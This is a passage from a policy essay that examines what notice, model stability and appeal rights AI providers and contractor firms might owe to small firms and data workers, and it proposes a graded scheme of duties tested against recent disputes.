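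Klein and colleagues' main remedies are for one side to buy the other or for both to sign a long-term contract. A six-person firm cannot buy an AI provider and can rarely negotiate with one. Klein and colleagues also mention the economist Victor Goldberg's view that some regulation serves the same purpose by protecting a "right to be served".

### Reliance that a provider has invited

A second argument is that if a provider encourages customers to plan on continued access, and they reasonably spend money on that basis, it should either maintain that access or give them time to change their plans. PeopleBrowsr made this argument against Twitter.

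The philosopher Robert Goodin gives a reason why a provider's public statements about its service bind it. According to *Promises and Contracts*, a commentary on his work, he thinks promises matter more because the expectations they raise "form crucial components in the plans of others" than because they are acts of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* also lists the expectations of the person owed an obligation among its proposed grounds. On this view, Google's statement in September 2026 that Gemini 2.5 would run "until further notice" created a responsibility even if it had no contractual force, because firms could sensibly stop preparing to leave the model.

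If the duty were based only on providers' statements, a provider could avoid it by promising nothing. Under its standard terms, access may already end within a month, so it could argue that nobody had reason to expect more. Worse, the duty would fall hardest on the most open providers. Anthropic, which publishes tentative retirement dates, would have a heavier duty than xAI, which states no minimum notice. Providers might respond by publishing less.

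A disclaimer in the terms does not cancel everything a company says elsewhere. If a provider recommends a model for long-running products and names a date until which the model should remain available, the provider cannot reasonably call every customer who believed it naive. The objection is otherwise sound. Reliance justifies holding providers to the notice periods and dates they publish, but a minimum notice period for providers that publish none needs a different justification.

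### Vulnerability to another's choices

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argues that people's responsibilities extend beyond those to whom they have made a commitment, because many others are vulnerable to their choices. *The Vulnerability Principle* states the rule that people acquire special responsibilities to protect others' interests to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, their choices. Applied to AI, the argument is that some people's livelihoods depend on decisions by a provider or a contractor firm, and that whoever controls such a decision is responsible for protecting those people from its avoidable harm.

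Goodin's opponents are voluntarists, who hold that special responsibilities bind only those who have agreed to them. A voluntarist would say that a provider owes its customers what their contract requires. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes Goodin's reply that responsibilities to dependent people "precede and constrain any bargain between the parties". A parent's duty to a child is a familiar example of a duty that does not come from a contract.

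The principle seems to imply too much. Suppose only one of the property firm's six employees understands its software. The firm is highly vulnerable to that engineer's decision to leave. Few people would say the engineer must stay, but most would expect some notice and a handover of the passwords. So the example supports a modest duty to leave with care, which is roughly what French law requires of a supplier, but not a duty to keep supplying.

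*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* raises a different difficulty, which is that vulnerability may explain what kind of protection somebody needs without explaining who should provide it. A data worker is vulnerable to the contractor firm, to the AI company that ordered the project and perhaps to a landlord. The commentary suggests that responsibilities often have mixed sources. For data workers, one plausible mixture is the worker's vulnerability and the company's control, so that each company answers for the decisions it makes.

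Goodin also did not want to abolish dependence. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, quotes his remark that total independence "is an illusory ideal" and explains that Goodin worried about dependence on resources that somebody else controls at their discretion. A right to welfare payments protects people by removing the official's discretion, although they still need the money. By analogy, a rule requiring Anthropic to name the breach when it closes an account would leave Belo just as reliant on Claude but less exposed to a mistake or a whim.

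The argument for a duty of care is weaker for companies than for people. A company's losses matter because they fall on its staff, owners and customers, who may be able to absorb them. A sole developer who loses a month's income may miss the rent, while a shareholder in a $60 billion company who loses a fraction of a per cent will probably not notice.

### Dependence as a ground of labour law

Guy Davidov, a labour lawyer, asks why the law protects employees at all. Davidov (2017), in *The Status of Uber Drivers*, finds two vulnerabilities in employment. One is subordination, or having to follow somebody else's rules with little say in them. The other is dependency, which includes relying on work for social and psychological needs, and in economic terms means being unable to spread one's risks. His argument for extending protection is this:

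1. Labour laws exist to counteract subordination and dependency.
2. A worker can be economically dependent without being subordinate.
3. Some protections, such as the minimum wage and collective bargaining, respond to dependency alone.

Conclusion: economically dependent workers should have those protections even if nobody directs their work.

Davidov would put these workers in an intermediate group of dependent contractors, but he classes Uber drivers as full employees because Uber monitors them through ratings and sets fares and pay. Many data workers seem to be in a similar position. When Mercor replaced a project that paid $21 an hour with one that paid $16, the people on the first project could accept the new rate or leave.

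Davidov accepts that someone who works a few hours a week for each of many platforms has spread the risk. That supports the contractor firms' defence that workers can join several platforms, but only where the platforms don't rely on the same AI company.

His test counts only a person's ability to spread risk within the same line of work. It ignores unrelated income, since otherwise a worker with a rich spouse would lose their rights. But if training AI models is a separate line of work from practising law, the test could awkwardly count an attorney with a busy practice as dependent because they train models on one platform for $400 an hour. That matters little for a rule that platforms must pay for finished work, but share of income seems a better guide to who should receive a payment to cushion the loss of a project.

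Davidov's argument does not extend to firms that buy API access. He criticises Californian judges for treating Uber's power to drop a driver at any time as evidence of employment, because ordinary trading partners have the same power. An AI provider's power to cut off a developer therefore doesn't make the developer resemble an employee. Davidov suggests that very small businesses which struggle to insure themselves may need new protections, but leaves the question to future research.

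### Accepting the risk and spreading it

The most direct argument against a duty is that customers knew the risk. The terms are public, and several providers sell comparable models. A firm that uses only one provider saves the cost of a second, so it should bear the losses that result from that choice.

The claim that customers can switch is true of many firms. Most of the applications Kim studied needed only a few new lines of code, though these changes usually kept them with the same provider. The claim does not fit firms with fine-tuned models well.

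A sensible firm would not necessarily have kept a second supplier. If the chance of a sudden cut-off is 2% a year, the expected loss for the simple version of the property firm is 2% of €11,200, or about €220 a year, while keeping a second model tested might cost €4,000. For the customised version, the expected loss is about €12,900 a year, while a second customised model would cost €64,000, or €32,000 a year if it lasted two years. In both cases the firm does better to rely on one provider and accept the risk. Cursor's users wanted a choice of models, so offering several protected the company at almost no extra cost.

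The 2% chance is an assumption, and a firm that put it at 10% should reconsider relying on one provider. At low odds, though, doing so is prudent, and the question is which side can reduce the loss more cheaply. This hardly matters for the simple firm, which can survive a loss of €11,200. But a few months' warning from the provider would save the customised firm far more than any precaution it could afford.

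Two suppliers can also fail at the same time. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of knowledge workers who lost access to language models, cites the November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The outage disrupted major online services simultaneously.

### What happened to output when access stopped

In the best-known natural experiment, Italy's data protection authority began a temporary block of ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) describes the block, which let researchers compare Italian software developers with developers in countries where the service still worked.

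*Beyond Code* (2025) matched Italian open-source developers with similar developers elsewhere and measured how the gap between them changed when Italy banned ChatGPT. The Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and afterwards it was not significantly different from its level before. Over a month of 20 working days, a 6.4% fall is a little more than one day's output per developer.

Other research found that the loss was uneven. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, also used the ban. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they found that less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. Some of them may have been relying on a tool that slowed them down.

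These results probably understate the effect of a full loss of access. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy, and people shared guides to getting round the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location. Some developers in the sample may never have used ChatGPT. The service was also only four months old, so few people had probably rebuilt their work around it, although some Italian developers already called it "an essential part" of their daily routine.

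Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner on this point. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* used diaries kept by knowledge workers, which can show where people get stuck but not how much money an employer lost. Time saved is also a poor measure of that loss. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed users about how their working time and output had changed since they adopted generative AI, and found a correlation of only 0.008 between the two changes. More than a third said their output had fallen. An hour saved by AI may go into other tasks, better work or longer breaks, so losing the tool need not reduce output by an hour's worth.

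All of this concerns people who use AI to help with their work, like Belo's staff. Many of them can carry on somewhat more slowly, and the Italian evidence gives little reason to think they need strong legal protection from an interruption of a few weeks. But a firm that sells a product running on a model has nothing to sell until it finds a replacement. Measurements of such firms' losses are hard to find, and the 6.4% fall among programmers can't be used to estimate them.

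### Higher prices and refused customers

A duty of care costs money, which a provider will try to recover. The usual argument against the duty is that the provider will raise everyone's prices or turn away customers who are no longer worth the cost of serving, so the duty will hurt the people it was meant to protect.

The price increase would depend on how many customers share the cost. Suppose keeping an old model running for three more months ties up €3 million of computing capacity. If 10,000 customers still use the model, that is €300 each, or 1% of the property firm's yearly bill. If only 200 are left, that is €15,000 each, and helping them move would be cheaper.

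A more serious risk is that a duty of care would lead providers to turn customers away. Reviewing a closed account might take €50 of staff time, which is several months' profit on a customer who pays €20 a month. A provider that owed everyone such a review might demand a deposit or stop accepting customers from places with a lot of fraud. Davidov similarly warns that giving everyone the same protection under labour law would force lawmakers to weaken it. This risk is a good reason to reserve the more expensive protections for people who really depend on the provider.

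The cost objection is much weaker for data workers. Davidov answered the claim that employment rights would ruin Uber by arguing that rides would probably cost somewhat more, and that this was no reason to let a company evade the law. Without a duty, data workers already bear the cost through unpaid waiting and lost projects.

Qian and colleagues show why it is hard to predict who will pay. Their model has one AI provider and two firms that compete to sell products built on it, such as legal assistants. The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for using the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data to train on, which determines the quality of its product, and finally sets its own price. Demand for firm 1's product is

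1 − p₁ + q₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + b(q₁ − q₂)

where p is price and q is quality. The number a measures how readily customers move to the cheaper product, and b how readily they move to the better one. A rule that makes quality easier to compare, such as a ban on fake reviews, raises b.

In this model, raising b always benefits consumers and the provider and always reduces the two firms' profits. The table shows one case calculated from the model's formulas, with a and both cost terms set to 1 and the quality of the untrained model set to 0. The units are arbitrary.

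| | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' gain | 0.160 | 0.177 | +11% |
| Provider's profit | 0.400 | 0.421 | +5% |
| Each firm's profit | 0.059 | 0.054 | −10% |
| Price of fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.122 | +95% |

Each firm trains on more data to keep up with its rival, and the provider nearly doubles the price of training, which leaves the firms with better products but less money.

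Rules that sharpen competition on price, which raise a, work differently. They can increase the firms' profits, because the provider may cut its own prices in response. They help consumers only when computing or data preparation is fairly expensive. When both are cheap, lower prices discourage the firms from improving their products, and consumers lose more in quality than they save. (One passage of policy advice in the paper reverses these conditions, but the formal results are clear.)

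Qian and colleagues' model shows that a provider can respond to a rule by changing its prices, even when the rule applies to somebody else. The model does not cover notice or appeals, so it does not predict what a duty of care would do. Because it has only one provider, it fits a firm tied to a fine-tuned AI model better than one that could switch providers in three days. If a duty of notice raised the price of fine-tuning, firms tied to fine-tuned models could end up paying for most of their own protection, though they might still prefer a slightly higher bill to the risk of a sudden closure.

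### Safety fixes, incumbents and careless customers

Requiring notice could also keep a dangerous model or an abusive account running. An exception for urgent risks deals with the worst cases, but it doesn't reduce the work of keeping older models safe. A provider that releases a model every two months and supports each for 12 months has six models to maintain, and supporting each for 18 months would raise that to nine. Whenever researchers find a new way around the safeguards, the provider has to test and repair every one. This is a strong argument against long guarantees of stability, but it has little bearing on whether providers should give reasons for their decisions or allow appeals.

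Another worry is that a duty would favour the largest providers. OpenAI can spread the cost of running old models and staffing an appeals team over far more customers than a start-up with one product can. The P2B Regulation exempts small platforms from its complaint rules for this reason. But a similar exemption for AI providers would leave out the customers of small providers, which are probably the most likely to run out of money and shut down.

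A duty could also have the opposite effect and help smaller providers compete. In Klein and colleagues' theory, customers pay extra for a supplier whose established name makes its promises believable. A cautious firm may avoid a newcomer without such a name, however good its model is. If the law guaranteed the same minimum notice from every provider, that firm could choose the newcomer with less risk. The guarantee would offer little protection if the newcomer went bankrupt, so the benefit would go mainly to smaller providers with sound finances.

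Finally, protection may reward carelessness. If providers had to compensate every customer they cut off, firms would have less reason to keep test data or avoid features that tie them to one company. French courts already refuse to treat a firm as dependent if it was free to find other customers and did not look. A similar limit would work here. Judges could ask how long a reasonably careful firm would need to switch providers, so that a firm with no tests would get no more time than one with 300.

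But some precautions are wasteful. Klein and colleagues point out that firms that fear hold-up pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need, and avoid useful investments that would tie them to a partner. A duty of notice would have done some good if it had persuaded the property firm to customise its model instead of settling for a worse product.

### Workers, small firms and large firms

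The case for a duty is strongest for data workers who depend on the work for their living. Davidov's and Goodin's arguments both apply to them directly, since they stand to lose their income. The hold-up argument applies less, because most have invested little in a particular platform beyond unpaid training and a good rating. The objection about spreading risk applies only to those with scarce skills or other clients. The safety objection hardly applies, because a company can stop a worker's access in an emergency and still pay for finished tasks.

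The case for a duty to small firms depends on how hard it is for them to switch. A firm that could change models in three days needs almost no notice, so the objections to requiring notice succeed in its case. Its account could still be closed by mistake, though, and Goodin's concern about discretion gives it a claim to hear the reasons. For a firm with a customised model, the hold-up argument also supports a duty, and the objection that the firm should have kept a spare fails once the costs are worked out. A duty could raise prices for both kinds of firm, and reviews would have to be cheap enough that providers did not turn small customers away.

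Large firms can usually protect themselves. They can negotiate notice periods, pay for a second supplier and give a provider reason to keep their business. Hold-up can affect them too, because they may invest very large sums in assets specific to one provider, but they can address it by contract before they spend the money. The main remaining argument for a duty to them is reliance. If a provider gives a large customer a date, it should keep to it, as it should with any other customer.

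## What notice, stability and appeal could be owed

The case for a duty is strongest for data workers who depend on the work for their income and for small firms with customised models, but it doesn't settle what anyone would owe them. Researchers and providers have suggested several answers, mostly about retired models, and lawmakers have written rules for related markets.

### Proposals and voluntary commitments

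Kim recommends longer notice and thinks providers can afford it, because so few customers leave after a retirement. Kim also proposes putting the warning in API responses and software logs, so that it reaches the running product. Email goes to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor who left long ago. Some developers in the study learned of a retirement only when their requests failed.

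Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined the public documents of five model providers and a hosting company and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of its retirement. Facchini is concerned with audits, because a company that tests a recruitment tool for bias needs to know that the tool still uses the model it tested. The paper proposes notice and stability clauses in contracts, and a field in every response that identifies the model that produced it.

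*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes requiring providers to disclose changes to a running model or test it again when it gains new capabilities, its behaviour shifts, or components such as safety filters change.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, cites research on ordinary software that recommends warning developers and naming a replacement before removing anything. It also cites an argument that ending a model is a "dispossession" that existing law and ethics do not adequately address. That view would protect people who used GPT-4o for companionship rather than income, so it goes well beyond economic dependence.

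OpenAI promises graded notice periods, and Anthropic publishes earliest retirement dates. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the commitments excellent first steps but wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models.

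The closest existing protections are the P2B Regulation's 30 days' notice and DORA's transition periods, but neither covers a small firm that buys API access. The simplest reform would be to extend the Data Act's duty to keep a service running during a switch to cases where the provider drops the customer.

### Whether longer notice works

Kim compared the dates of developers' code changes with shutdown dates and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, with a year's notice.

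The 13% figure is probably too low. Kim's data end in September 2026, about a month after the Assistants API closed, and usually only 27% of late moves happen within a month. If the rest follow at the usual pace, the final share will be more than a third. Developers also had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which may have prompted them to plan earlier than they would for a change of model name.

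In four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, 59% to 97% of moves were late, before Kim's corrections for mislabelled cases. A late move does not always mean a broken product. Among genuine late moves, Kim's coders classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Longer notice seems to help, but many developers will miss even a long deadline if the only warning is an email.

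A provider could therefore combine the response warnings that Kim proposes with a short, announced test. It might switch the old model off for an hour, a month before retiring it. A firm that had missed every message would lose an hour of service but still have a month to act.

### Three ways to set the length

The simplest rule gives every customer the same minimum notice period. Anyone can check whether a provider has followed it, without arguing about the customer's circumstances. Its weakness is that the same period applies to a firm that needs three days and a firm that needs eight months.

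A rule based on how long customers need to move fits the harm better, but the provider cannot see inside their products, and customers have an incentive to exaggerate how long they need. Sorting customers into broad categories avoids most of this problem. The provider knows which customers have fine-tuned models because it hosts them, so it could owe those customers longer notice without asking them anything. This rule would still miss some customers who would find it hard to move, such as those whose applications look up documents before answering.

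French courts start from the length of the relationship when they decide how much notice is owed, and applying that rule takes only billing records. But a long-standing customer may be able to switch providers in an afternoon. The rule also rewards firms for staying with one provider, which deepens the dependence it is meant to relieve. It works especially badly for model retirements. If customers of the same model have different final dates, the provider has to run the model until the last of them, so it might as well give everyone the longest notice period.

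The table applies the three rules to the property firm and the firm with sixty prompts, with invented lengths of supply.

| Customer | Time needed | Six months for everyone | Three months, or twelve with a customised model | One month per year of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property firm, standard model, customer for four years | 3 days | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Firm with sixty prompts, customer for one year | 9 weeks | Enough | Enough | Nearly 5 weeks short |
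| Property firm, customised model, customer for two years | 8 months | 2 months short | Enough | 6 months short |

The middle rule is the only one that covers all three, and it burdens the provider less than giving everyone six months' notice, as long as few customers have customised models. But it could discourage providers from offering customisation. To limit that, the law could let a provider repeat the customisation on the replacement model at its own expense instead of giving twelve months' notice. The provider usually already holds the training examples.

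### Keeping the model and the price the same

A pinned version is a model name that should always refer to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they studied offer dated or numbered names, but only five document names that customers can pin. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify which model is answering.

Even a model pinned to a dated version can behave differently over time. Facchini had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In September 2025, founders from elite universities got €16,950 more on average than the others. A year later, under the same dated model name, the gap was about a quarter smaller, at €12,966. Facchini could not establish why, because the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered. OpenAI says that changes to its infrastructure can alter an unchanged model's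 output a few times a year. Anthropic promises more than the other providers Facchini studied, but its promise excludes infrastructure, safety filters and default settings.

Excluding safety filters is reasonable. Anthropic put a new filter on Fable 5 when it restored the model in July 2026, which a rule against changing a pinned model would have forbidden. A sensible duty would fix the weights, let the provider change the filters, and require it to announce changes that customers are likely to notice. Pinning costs little while a model is in general use but becomes expensive later, since the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with their number, according to Anthropic.

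A limit on price changes would stop a provider from using the notice period to extract money. A provider could double the €30,000 yearly bill of the property firm with a customised model, and the extra €60,000 over two years would still be less than the €64,000 cost of rebuilding elsewhere. A price freeze during the notice period would let the firm rebuild while paying the old price. A permanent cap would go too far, since computing costs change, and providers would set higher prices at the start to protect themselves. The freeze should also cover redirects, so that customers of a retired model do not pay its successor's price without agreeing to it.

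For data workers, the equivalent is a fixed rate for the announced length of a project. Mercor would then have had to pay something for the weeks it had promised if it ended Musen early.

### When extended support pays

A provider could keep a model running past its announced shutdown date for customers who have not moved. Suppose 1,000 customers remain, each would lose $500 a day without the model, and running it costs $100,000 a day. The extension prevents $500,000 of losses a day, five times its cost. It breaks even at 200 customers, and below that it would be cheaper to help them move.

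Kim's figures give some idea of how long that might take. Of the moves that came after a shutdown, 9% happened within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. At that pace, 730 of the 1,000 customers would remain after a month and 450 after three. Over those three months the extension would cost $9 million and prevent about $30 million of losses, and it would still be worth continuing at that point.

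This assumes that customers use the time. If they all wait until the extension ends, they will lose just as much three months later, and the delay will have cost $9 million. Developers in Kim's data were often repairing something that had already failed, and would presumably hurry less if it still worked.

Charging for the extension gives customers a reason to leave. To cover the $100,000 daily cost, the fee would be $100 a day each for 1,000 customers, $222 for 450 and $500 for 200. A fee also accounts for differences in customers' losses. Fifty customers who would each lose $5,000 a day without the model would willingly pay $2,000 a day each to keep it, although a rule based only on the number of customers would have closed it long before. The provider needs no information about their businesses, because customers show how much they need the model by paying.

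The dedicated capacity that OpenAI may sell after a shutdown would cost a six-person firm too much, so a duty would be more useful if it required providers to extend shared access at a published price. The extension would also need a final date, perhaps a year after the original shutdown date, because the provider has to keep repairing the old model's safeguards for as long as anyone uses it.

### Releasing old weights

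A provider could publish the weights of a retired model, so that customers or hosting companies could run it. This would give the strongest stability, since nobody could withdraw the model, and the provider would pay nothing to keep it running. But rivals could study it, and the provider would lose whatever it could still earn from the technology.

Releasing a model's weights carries a greater safety risk because it can't be undone. Anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away, and the provider cannot add a filter when researchers find a new danger. That might be acceptable for an old model that writes property descriptions no better than freely available models do. It would be reckless for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. Customers would also need somebody to host the model, so a small firm would still depend on a supplier, though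 it could choose among several.

Escrow is a middle course in which an independent party holds a copy of a model and releases it, or lets people use it, only under agreed conditions. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a proposal for "evidentiary model escrow", which would keep models for use as evidence. Commercial escrow could also cover a provider's bankruptcy, when notice periods would be useless and a promise to keep model weights, such as Anthropic's, would lapse. The escrow holder would need strong security, because a stolen copy would do as much damage as a published one.

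### What an appeal would need

Providers can easily give written reasons that name the broken rule. A review by someone who took no part in the original decision takes more work, but Belo's case suggests that a second look by the same team would add little.

The deadline for deciding an appeal matters most to firms whose product has stopped. The property firm's margin is about €2,400 a day, so the two weeks that EU law allows platforms for reviewing a worker's complaint would cost it nearly €34,000, more than it pays its provider in a year. Two working days would be a more suitable limit for an established business account. If the provider missed the limit, it would have to restore access until it decided, unless it had recorded an urgent risk. This would give the provider a reason to decide on time even if no regulator intervened.

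Continued access during the review is the hardest to grant, because some of the accused are guilty. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 90% chance that the property firm has done nothing wrong. Cutting it off then has an expected cost of about €2,200 a day in undeserved losses, so keeping it connected is better unless a guilty customer would do more than about €22,000 of harm a day. A spammer would probably do less than that, but someone breaking into a hospital's computers could do so much more that even a small chance of guilt would justify an immediate cut-off.

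A provider can often avoid that choice by blocking one user or making an account read-only. Similarly, when OpenAI closed its Evals platform, a tool for testing models, it made customers' existing tests read-only on 31 October 2026, a month before the shutdown scheduled for 30 November. Data workers can instead receive their usual pay during an investigation. A worker who normally earns $21 an hour for 29 hours a week could lose access at once and receive $1,218 over two weeks.

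An outside mediator is independent of the provider, unlike an internal reviewer, and could look at evidence that the customer must not see. But mediation takes weeks, and a mediator can only recommend an outcome. If a case cost €2,000, mediation would be worth the money for the property firm but far too expensive for somebody with a €20 subscription.

### A graded scheme

The lightest scheme built from these options would only make providers' published promises binding. A much heavier one would require a good reason for dropping any customer, as Wisconsin law requires of companies that drop dealers. The scheme below lies between them and gives more protection to people who are more dependent.

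| Who | Notice | Stability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any business that pays for a model | Three months before a retirement, or before an account closes without a breach | Pinned weights and old prices until the notice ends | Written reasons, access to records, review within two working days |
| Small firm with a customised model it cannot take away | Twelve months, or free retraining on the replacement | The same, plus a shared paid extension | The same, plus a mediator |
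| Sole builder in a provider's store | 30 days before removal without a breach | None | Written reasons and human review |
| Any data worker | News that a project is ending, passed on within two days | The agreed rate for the announced length of the project | Written reasons, human review, pay for finished work |
| Data worker who earns more than half of their income from one AI company's projects | Two weeks, or two weeks' average pay | The same | The same, plus a mediator |

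Firms with 250 or more staff, the EU's usual cutoff for medium-sized companies, could agree to different terms. Smaller firms could not waive their rights, because providers would otherwise add a waiver to their online terms. The amount of notice would depend on category, so firms would not have to prove their dependence and would gain nothing by being careless.

The income test for workers counts their combined income from all projects for the same AI company, whichever contractor firm pays them. Contractor firms would have to tell workers which AI company the work is for.

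### Exceptions and enforcement

A provider could act without notice to obey a legal order, stop an urgent security threat or respond to a serious breach. Each exception should last only as long as its cause, and the provider should have to explain its decision afterwards. Facchini reports that OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would close on 14 January 2027, with half the promised six months' notice, and gave no reason. Customers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI relied on its exception for safety and compliance or missed its own minimum. Facchini also found that Mistral, a French provider, gave three months' notice instead of six for one model.

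Models labelled as previews could have a shorter minimum notice period of two weeks, as they do at OpenAI and Google. Providers might then label every model a preview. Treating any preview on sale for more than six months as a finished product would limit this.

The cheapest way to enforce notice is through the contract. A provider that gave too little notice could owe each customer one month's average fees for every missing month, calculated from its own bills. For GPT-4.1, a customer paying €2,500 a month would receive €7,500 for three missing months. That would not cover a serious loss, but a provider with 10,000 such customers would owe €75 million, enough to encourage it to give full notice.

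Contracts protect people less well when accounts are closed or work goes unpaid, because the person affected may have little money and few records. A public authority could handle complaints about both and publish how many closures providers reverse. The weak record of the P2B Regulation suggests that rights do little without an active enforcer. In the EU, the Commission already supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and could take on the retirement rules. Labour inspectors are better placed to pursue contractor firms. No authority could easily enforce a Kenyan worker's claim against a platform that had left Kenya, unless the platform had paid a deposit before it began recruiting there.

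### The scheme applied to the disputes

| Dispute | What the scheme would have required | Would the outcome have changed? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | Three months' supply and written reasons, unless its contract validly provided for less | Probably. Direct access returned in about six weeks, well within the notice | No right to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Cursor, 2026 | The notice in its own contract, and reasons | No. OpenAI gave both | No right to Astra |
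| xAI's eight models, May 2026 | Three months at the old prices | Yes, by about twelve weeks | A provider short of capacity might prefer to pay the penalty |
| Gemini 2.5, 2026 | Service until 2 February 2027 | Yes, by two months | Customers would still have to move |
| GPT-4.1, 2026–27 | The six months OpenAI promises | Yes, by three months | OpenAI could claim a safety reason |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | An explanation afterwards | No. Anthropic gave one | No compensation for lost sales |
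| Belo, April 2026 | The rule it had allegedly broken, and a review within two working days | Hardly. It got its accounts back in 15 hours | A second reviewer can repeat the mistake |
| Agricultural firm, April 2026 | The same, with access to its bills | Probably | Its staff would still have lost working time |
| Appen's Google raters, 2024 | News within two days | Slightly. Google gave 59 days' notice | The work still ends |
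| Remotasks in Kenya, 2024 | Pay for finished work, and two weeks' notice or pay for dependent workers | Yes, if anyone could enforce it | The company had left the country |
| Mercor's Musen project, 2025 | The agreed rate until the end of the year | Yes, by about $1,000 for a typical worker | The next project can pay less |
| Mercor's pause after the breach, 2026 | Two weeks' average pay for dependent workers | Yes | The pause could last longer |

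The scheme would most help people who got little warning of an ordinary business decision. It would have changed little for Cursor, which had a good contract, or for the customers of Fable 5, whose supplier was obeying an order. Three months' notice to Windsurf would have lasted longer than the dispute, because the sale that Anthropic objected to fell through within that time. A notice period can therefore preserve a business relationship, as well as ease its end, when the reason for leaving may disappear.

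A more serious gap is that a provider could follow every rule in the scheme and still withhold each new model. If it had to sell new models to existing customers on the same terms as everybody else, it would have to supply its most capable technology even to a rival it distrusts. OpenAI and SpaceX took three months to agree on safeguards for such an arrangement, and a general rule could not settle those details in advance.

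The scheme also lets providers end a relationship for a poor reason, as long as they give notice. A provider could drop a small firm for competing with one of its own products, and the firm's only protection would be three months to find another provider. If every alternative is much worse, the firm would have to rely on the competition rules of France, Germany or Italy, or persuade the provider to change its mind.
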